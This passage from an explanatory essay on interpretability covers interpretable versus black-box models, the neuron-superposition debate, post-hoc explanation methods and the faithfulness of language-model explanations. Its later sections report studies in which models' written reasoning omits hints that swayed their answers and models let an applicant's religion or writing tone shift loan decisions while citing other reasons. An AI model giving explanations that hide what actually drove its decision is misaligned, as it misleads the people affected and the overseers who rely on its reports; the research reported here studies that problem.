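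where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data to find a list and prove that no other list of rules scored better. That proof is a guarantee about the result of training, so the model has algorithmic transparency as well as being short.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. The Florida comparison therefore shows that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate, but it does not show that complexity never improves accuracy. Rudin's evidence about complexity comes from other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods performed about equally well.

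The Rashomon effect gives a general reason to expect good simple models. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin presents this as likely, and it should be least likely where one type of model clearly beats the rest. The claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, like a lender's records. For images, where deep learning has a large advantage, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. These are roughly as accurate as the networks they are based on.

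Finally, Rudin objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. While working to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the records and retraining the models.

### What readability costs in accuracy

On some problems, a model that people can follow performs almost as well as a black box. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to an American health survey. Performance, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine, 0.8405 for logistic regression and 0.8440 for the best black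 box, a large pretrained network. The network took about 19 minutes to process the test cases, while the boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

The choice of features mattered more than the choice of model. Earlier models had scored about 0.89 because they included things people usually learn or undergo after heart trouble starts, such as a diagnosis of coronary disease. Removing two such features lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

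The boosting machine caught 75 percent of the women's heart attacks and 89 percent of the men's. The researchers nearly closed that gap by editing the model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. But separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and they also worked on XGBoost, so this repair doesn't require a readable model.

On other problems, interpretable models do perform worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The gap between XGBoost and logistic regression on the American loans described earlier was about the same. *TabArena* (2025), an ongoing benchmark for tabular data, measures the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. If the given method's error were 10 percent and the best method's were 7 percent, the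 difference would count as 30 percent. The average was 30.6 percent for tuned linear models and 9.1 percent for XGBoost.

The performance of linear models is a poor guide to that of interpretable models in general, though. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701, close to XGBoost's 0.716. On another, it scored only 0.358 against XGBoost's 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932. On a third, even the decision tree was well below XGBoost, at 0.448 against 0.638. The only interpretable method to come close there was the paper's own, XNNTab, at 0.634. XNNTab is a neural network, and its claim to be interpretable depends on finding meaningful parts inside it.

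Among methods people usually call interpretable, Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting machines did best across 216 datasets. In sorting cases into two classes, as in approving loans, most of the other methods had no clear ranking. A lender may therefore have to try several, which takes computing time. A program that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the standard method. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, but considers this minor compared with the harm a flawed model can do.

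Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. They take a lender's past records and a new application as input, and make a prediction without further training. In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764 on 14 loan datasets, against 0.750 for the best conventional method, CatBoost, which combines decision trees. In a separate test on samples of only 750 loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. Simple models used to be a safe choice for small datasets, because complex ones had too little data to learn from.

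Besides ranking borrowers, a lender has to estimate how many will default. TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by less than a tenth of a point. A bank would have to correct TabPFN-3's probabilities before using them to decide how much money to hold against losses.

Some researchers try to make the new models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of such a network so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88 percent, within 0.2 percent of the original. A loan applicant could see which past borrowers counted and by how much. The network still computes the weights, so the applicant couldn't see why those borrowers counted as similar.

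Rudin proposes banning black boxes for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. *No silver bullet*, a critique of relying on such models, objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, which a legal ban would need. A list of methods to try could be enough for the reporting requirement.

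A medical objection is that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites this argument and adds that many real problems are too complicated for interpretable models. Lipton warns against giving up accuracy just to satisfy an institution's prejudice against new methods. Yet Rudin's rule would let a doctor use a black box that performed better. The two sides disagree mostly about how often black boxes do perform better, and the comparisons above suggest that this varies widely between datasets.

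The rule would also need to define "equally well". On the heart survey, the difference between the best black box and the boosting machine was 0.001, which would matter to hardly anyone. XGBoost's lead on the American loans also looked small, but in the simulation it let a cautious lender approve more people.

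## Whether neural networks can be broken into meaningful parts

The obvious parts of a neural network are its units, or neurons. If a person could understand what each neuron meant, even a huge network would be much closer to decomposable. For years most researchers thought interpreting individual neurons was hopeless and looked for parts that were easier to interpret. In late 2026 some of them argued that the neurons had been interpretable all along.

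Most of this research concerns large language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, the network keeps a running list of numbers. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from this list. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the running list. To find out what a neuron means, researchers usually run the model on many texts and look for what the texts that strongly activate the neuron have in common.

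### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers often couldn't find a single meaning for a neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts a similar, earlier finding from brain research, in which the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

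The standard explanation for artificial networks is superposition. A network that has more concepts to store than neurons gives each concept a combination of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Here are three concepts in two neurons (in many newer models, activations can be negative):

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 |

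On a graph with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, the concepts are three arrows 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network can check for a concept by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and adding the results. If only a cat is present, "cat" scores 1 and the others score −0.5. A later neuron that ignores negative scores gets all three right.

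Superposition suits concepts that rarely appear together, because their activations interfere when they do. A picture of a cat and a car gives (0.5, 0.87), so each of them scores only 0.5. With all three concepts present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture. Superposition also works better in large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

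Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts, so no label for it would be very useful. If large networks store concepts this way, the meaningful parts are the directions, which researchers have to find.

### Finding the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place inside it. Call one such record x. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list, whose entries are

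fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ·x means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to entry i. Training adjusts the e's, c's, d's and b to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity, with weight λ, so the autoencoder learns to use a few entries at a time and leave the rest at zero. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second penalty by shrinking every f and stretching every d. Researchers also call the entries features, but these are learned, unlike input features such as income or age.

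An autoencoder that had found the three arrows above would turn the cat's (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which correctly shows the cat and nothing else. But if it used the same arrows to score the concepts, it would turn the cat and car together into (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuild the activations at half their size. An autoencoder can therefore find the right concepts and still lose part of what the network computed.

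Researchers then label each learned feature by reading the texts that activate it most. To test a label, they change the feature's value, put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how the output changes. In the best-known example, Anthropic identified millions of learned features in its model Claude Sonnet in 2024. The features responded to the same concept across languages and in images, according to a summary posted under *i am the golden gate bridge*. One feature stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers raised its value far above its normal range, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

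That is good evidence that the direction has something to do with bridges, but weaker evidence that it means "Golden Gate Bridge" at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that pushed a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one task but, added together, produced an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained these directions specially, so they may be rare among the ones autoencoders find, but a test at one strength can't rule them out.

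The rebuilt activations also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people missed this because papers reported the damage as a small rise in loss, the measure of how far off a model's predictions are. When the loss is already low, a small rise can correspond to a large difference in the computing power used for training.

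Labels for individual learned features can also miss what the features do in combination. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 120 overlaps, each made up of the tokens that activate both features in a pair. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs of arranging and sorting, but their overlap contained verbs for adding and removing. Six of the overlaps had no describable pattern.

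By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

### The dispute over single neurons

Some researchers still considered neurons a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a model's behaviour through its neurons took no more parts than tracing it through a sparse autoencoder. The argument reached a wide audience in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it.

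Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, where researchers had once found almost no readable neurons, 99 to 100 percent were now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. If superposition explained the unreadable neurons, the small networks should have combined unrelated concepts in the same neuron. This is strong evidence about InceptionV1, but recognizing images is a much narrower task than predicting any text.

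Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and used different criteria, so comparing them doesn't show how much neurons have improved.

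The 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Another began training as a detector for the letters "iy", grew to include "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata argues that neurons grow by small, sensible steps rather than by packing in whatever fits. That may well explain how several jobs came to share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still doesn't know which of its triggers the text contained.

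It is also easy to invent a shared feature after seeing what a neuron responds to. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a V shape found in both. Because a label has to predict something new, this one is better than "cats and cars" only if the neuron also responds to other V shapes.

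Cammarata's colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, for example, few random passages will contain one.

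A harder test was to switch a neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then replace its activations token by token with ones guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore left out about a quarter of what these neurons contributed, even for strong activations, which descriptions fit best.

Tigges and colleagues argue that the weak activations matter much less. The model they tested sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they kept the 320 strongest activations out of 4,096 within the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a 2.9 percent rise may reflect a larger drop in ability than it appears to.

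*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it seem to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

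To read the outputs, they used the J-lens, a tool that estimates which concepts a list of numbers inside the model represents. The J-lens averages over many positions in many texts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A better lens could therefore change the 1 percent figure.

The label "John" predicts the model's next word quite well, but it doesn't show which John the model is representing. To find that out, a reader has to look at other neurons.

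Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both camps may be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running list of numbers, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the network to work well.

Other researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Both replied before Goodfire and Anthropic published their November results. Those results address Potts's criticism better than Hilton's, because labels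 for most neurons still don't come close to explaining what the neurons do together.

A more specific worry is that the results may depend on the texts used to obtain them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. People study a model's internals partly to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits ordinary text may fail.

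### From labelled parts to the whole model

Even if every neuron had an accurate label, the model still wouldn't be simulatable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels for a single token.

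The labels would also not be enough for decomposability, since Lipton's definition covers parameters and calculations too. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect list of concepts would leave the connections between them in superposition. Two concepts that never occur together can have a strong connection that looks important but does nothing useful, so a reader who knew what both concepts meant would still draw the wrong conclusion from the weight between them.

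Labelled parts could still help with narrower questions. A regulator who suspects that a lender's neural network uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race could switch off the neurons whose labels mention neighbourhood and see whether the decisions change. If they did, the lender would have to explain why, but if they didn't, the network might still be using neighbourhood through neurons with other labels. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and the automated description of their John neuron doesn't mention John.

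## Explaining a decision after it is made

Switching neurons off requires access to the inside of the model, which a refused loan applicant doesn't have. Many post-hoc explanations, which come after the decision, don't need that access. Lipton saw it as an advantage that a lender can use them to explain an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy. But different methods can give very different explanations of the same decision, even when all the explanations are correct.

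### One refusal and three explanations

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant's income is at least $30,000 and debt is at most $10,000, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. An applicant with an income of $25,000 and a debt of $12,000 gets a 0. This model is easy to understand without help, so we can easily check each method's explanation of it.

The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount while the others stay the same:

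∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …)

For logistic regression, the gradient's entry for feature i is wᵢp(1 − p), which is largest for borderline applicants. For images, researchers use the gradient to highlight the pixels that most affect the output, though Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different set of highlights. In the loan example, the gradient is (0, 0) because one more dollar of income or one less of debt would not change the refusal. The output of any decision tree is constant between its jumps, so the XGBoost model with 1,414 trees has a gradient of zero for practically every applicant.

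Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among features, a method they named SHAP. To apply it here, take a reference applicant whom the model approves, with an income of 40 and a debt of 5. Let v(S) be the output for a mixed application that takes the features in the set S from the refused applicant and the rest from the reference. With n features, the share of feature i is

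φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In other words, start with the reference application and swap in the refused applicant's features one by one. Note how much the output changes when feature i goes in, and average this over every possible order. With two features there are two orders:

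| Order | Change when income goes in | Change when debt goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −1 | 0 |
| Debt first | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The shares add up to −1, the difference between the refusal and the reference applicant's approval. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of assigning shares meets three conditions. The shares must account for the whole output, a missing feature must get zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's share must not fall.

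The proof assumes that someone has already chosen values to replace the missing features. SHAP software commonly averages over many applicants instead of using a single reference. If 60 percent of applicants qualified for the loan, income and debt would each get −0.3 instead of −1/2. For models with many features, the software has to estimate the shares, since even 23 features allow more than eight million sets.

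Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method meant for the people whom a decision affects. In their example, a bank tells someone with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. An ideal counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change v that would alter the decision c:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

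The nearest application that the example model approves has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, so both features must change. This counterfactual describes only the model. Earning more might also change other facts about the applicant, and someone appealing the refusal might want to dispute the limits themselves. Wachter and colleagues add that several counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one alone, because some features are easier to change than others.

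All three results are correct. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, the Shapley values divide up the gap between two applicants, and the counterfactual identifies a change that would be enough to alter the decision. People make mistakes when they use one result as if it were another. An applicant might conclude from the zero gradient that income doesn't matter, or from the −1/2 that raising income would get them halfway to a loan, when raising income alone would not change the decision.

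Suppose instead that the lender approves anyone who has an income of at least 30 *or* a debt of at most 10. The lender still refuses the applicant, the gradient is still zero and the Shapley values remain −1/2 each, but changing one feature is now enough to get approval. Whether 5 more in income or 2 less in debt is the smaller change depends on how the lender compares the two. An applicant who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which rule the lender was using.

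### Nearby models and similar cases

A gradient of zero is not much help to someone who is prepared to make larger changes. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, looks at a wider neighbourhood. It makes up many variants z of the case x, records the model's output f(z) for each, and fits a simple model g to those outputs, usually a linear one with only a few features. Variants close to the original count for more:

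minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance from the original case, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With a small σ in the loan example, nearly all the weight goes to applications that the model also refuses, so the fitted line is flat and LIME gives the same answer as the gradient. For the same model and applicant, a larger σ includes some approved applications, so income gets a positive weight and debt a negative one.

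LIME can reveal problems that a test score misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it correctly classified 94 percent of the messages held out from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

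Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where LIME fails. For images, LIME switches patches on and off, so it can't explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia. If the model's output curves sharply near the case, no straight line will fit it. Users can measure how badly the line fits the made-up variants and report that along with the explanation.

Explanation by example explains a decision by showing past cases that the model treats as similar. For a neural network, Lipton describes picking the cases whose unit activations are closest to those of the case being explained. In the first of the two small networks described earlier, someone who has only moved house and someone who has only changed jobs both produce activations of (1, 0), so the network treats them as identical even though their applications differ in both features.

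The second small network gives the same outputs for all four applicants, but in this network the same two people produce (1, 0) and (0, 1). The person who moved is now closest to the people who did neither or both, who are at (0, 0) and aren't flagged. Similar cases can therefore reveal things about a model's inner workings that its outputs don't, but the applicant would have to know that "similar" means similar in the network's internal representation.

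### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper first released in August 2025 and revised in November 2026, turned the problem with the two loan rules into a general theory. They start with a class F of all the functions that, for all the recipient knows, the model f might be. The recipient then learns the model's output for one case x₀, and later an explanation of it. Each step may reduce the number of candidates:

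F_predict = the functions in F with the same output at x₀ as f

F_explain = the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation is also correct

To be informative, an explanation must restrict what the model might do in other cases, not merely rule out a candidate. The explanation is informative if, for other cases picked at random, there is a positive probability that some function in F_predict gives them a set of outputs that no function in F_explain could give them. Otherwise, the recipient has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

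Besides gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals, Günther and colleagues studied anchors. An anchor is a simple rule that covers the case, such as "income below 30", together with the share of cases under the rule that get the same decision. They proved these results:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on steepness, or any polynomial | the steepness is limited and can't change too fast, or the polynomial has limited degree and coefficients |
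| SHAP | any decision tree, or any additive model built from trees | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | any decision tree | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is any decision tree |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | the tree has limited depth, or the function has limited steepness and the recipient also learns the counterfactual's score |
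| Nearest counterfactual | – | the model is any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function |

The two loan rules show why it matters whether a counterfactual is the nearest. Both rules approve an application with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, so an applicant who is told only that this is one way to get a loan can't tell which rule the lender uses. If the lender also guarantees that no smaller change would work, the applicant can rule out the "or" rule. In practice, though, programs use shortcuts to find counterfactuals, and these don't guarantee that the result is the nearest one.

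The proof for gradients is short. Suppose the recipient knows that the model is differentiable and always within a tiny amount ε of some linear function. If the model were exactly linear, its value and gradient at x₀ would determine it everywhere. Take any function g in this class that equals the true model f at x₀ but has a different gradient there, and pick any number of other cases at random.

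None of these cases will be exactly at x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can build a new function that equals f in the inner half of the ball, equals g outside the ball, and changes smoothly in between. The new function has the same value and gradient at x₀ as f, so the recipient can't use the gradient to rule it out. But it gives all the other cases the same outputs as g. If the ball is small enough, the new function also stays within ε of a linear function inside the ball, because f and g are continuous and agree at x₀. Since this works for every g, the recipient learns nothing about the other cases from the gradient.

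The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP seems ideal for them. For each feature, it gives the height of that feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. But if the curve can jump at any point, knowing its height at an income of $25,000 doesn't help predict its height at $25,001. Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations of the same kind, provided that, in the case of anchors, they don't overlap.

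Lenders don't use arbitrary functions, though. Someone could in principle combine the 1,414 trees of the XGBoost model into one tree at most 9,898 questions deep. Its depth is limited, so by the theorem its SHAP values are informative. But the proof relies on a sample of about 2⁹⁸⁹⁸ applicants, a number with 2,980 digits, so the guarantee has no practical value. Under the definition, an explanation is either informative or uninformative, and Günther and colleagues name measuring how much it reveals as the natural next step.

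A better reply is that training probably doesn't produce models with a tiny, isolated bump around one applicant. In the proofs, an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty, but most people would accept conclusions that are likely to be true. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future research, and accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs.

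The theorems also assume that features vary continuously, meaning that two applicants almost never have exactly the same income. The proof for SHAP depends on this assumption, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no feature or a count of missed payments, where thousands of applicants share the same value.

Even so, an applicant has little reason to assume that the model is smooth. Günther and colleagues give the example of a random forest whose decision changes back a short distance from the counterfactual. An applicant who aimed for an income of 30 and reached 31 might be refused again. The lender could prevent this by restricting the model so that more income or less debt never hurts an application. Then a counterfactual with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 would guarantee approval to anyone with at least that income and at most that debt whose application was otherwise the same. The lender would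 have to tell applicants about the restriction, since the guarantee depends on it.

### Disagreement between methods

Methods also disagree on real data. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between the methods' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A lender required to name the main reasons for a refusal could therefore name different ones depending on its software.

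The loan example shows that methods can disagree without any of them having failed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different things. Before drawing any conclusion, it recommends checking, for instance, that both methods explain the same output and fill in missing features in the same way. That is good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't tell the lender which calculation an applicant needs.

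One method can also give different results for the same person. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands while keeping the classifier fixed. Across six setups, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people, but for 45 to 94 percent, the class stayed the same while the share SHAP gave to age changed a lot. When Patel reran each method, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. In four of the six setups, LIME's variation between runs was at least as large as any effect of the age bands.

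The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. So a lender that uses one method may be fairly safe listing only the main reasons, but it is not safe printing exact shares.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations are unavoidably unstable because they approximate a complicated model with a simpler one built by a separate procedure. This argument and Rudin's similar one are fair criticisms of simplified copies such as LIME's, but not of a gradient or a nearest counterfactual. Günther and colleagues warn instead that whoever supplies an explanation can manipulate it.

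### Explanations in words

A written explanation is easier to read than a list of shares, but it may reflect the model even less. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another explained the strategy. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its explanations might not describe the first model's decisions faithfully, "however plausible they appear". Lipton sees the same risk whenever developers design explanations to satisfy people, and compares it with college admissions, where officers have cited virtues such as "leadership" to disguise racial or gender discrimination.

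Language models can write both a decision and the reasons for it. They often write the reasoning first, as a chain of thought, but the answer may not depend on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that stated reasoning tends to reflect the model's actual process when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. In other cases, a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

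Researchers can test whether a model's explanation of its answer is faithful by adding a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young applied the test to 12 models with public parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total.

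Hints influenced the model's answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the model's stated reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same runs produced overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a separate keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the information, but final answers may also leave it out because they are shorter. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

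In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in decisions more realistic than exam questions with artificial hints, including decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and had seven language models approve or reject both. If a difference shifted decisions in one direction, they checked how often the models gave it as a reason in the cases where the decision changed. They called the influence unstated if at most 30 percent of the responses in those cases did so.

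Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, but gave religion as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications written in a formal tone by 4.4 percentage points, also mostly without mentioning the tone.

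*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes many tests of faithfulness for ignoring that a language model can randomly give different answers to the same question. A single changed decision is therefore weak evidence, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they can't easily explain a consistent shift over thousands of pairs. A bigger concern is that the two versions in a pair may have differed in more than one respect. A language model wrote them, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of the candidate influences because the versions failed a quality check. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

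An explanation can leave out a small influence and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

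(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 36.5 percent, so every model's explanations carried some information. But any sensible account of the case might help predictors, even if it isn't faithful. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

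The replacements did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with the replacements, and the gap was smaller for the other four families. Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making. That seems right, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons an outsider could have supplied. Since the predictors were language models, the scores also don't measure how much a person would learn from the explanations.

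About 6 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

Some explanations are easier to check because they commit the model to a specific prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a language model propose a change to the input that would alter its own decision, and tests whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models couldn't reliably propose the smallest such change, and altered either too much or too little. A loan applicant who followed a suggestion that changed too little would be refused again.

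## What it means to trust a model

Researchers often defend explanations by arguing that people won't trust a model without them. But "trust" can refer to several attitudes, and an explanation that supports one may do nothing for the others.

### What people may mean by trust

Trust can simply mean confidence that a model is accurate. Lipton points out that a good enough test score could provide that confidence by itself. Trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model, and someone may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no practical use. A lender might want its customers to feel this way, but the feeling isn't evidence that the model works.

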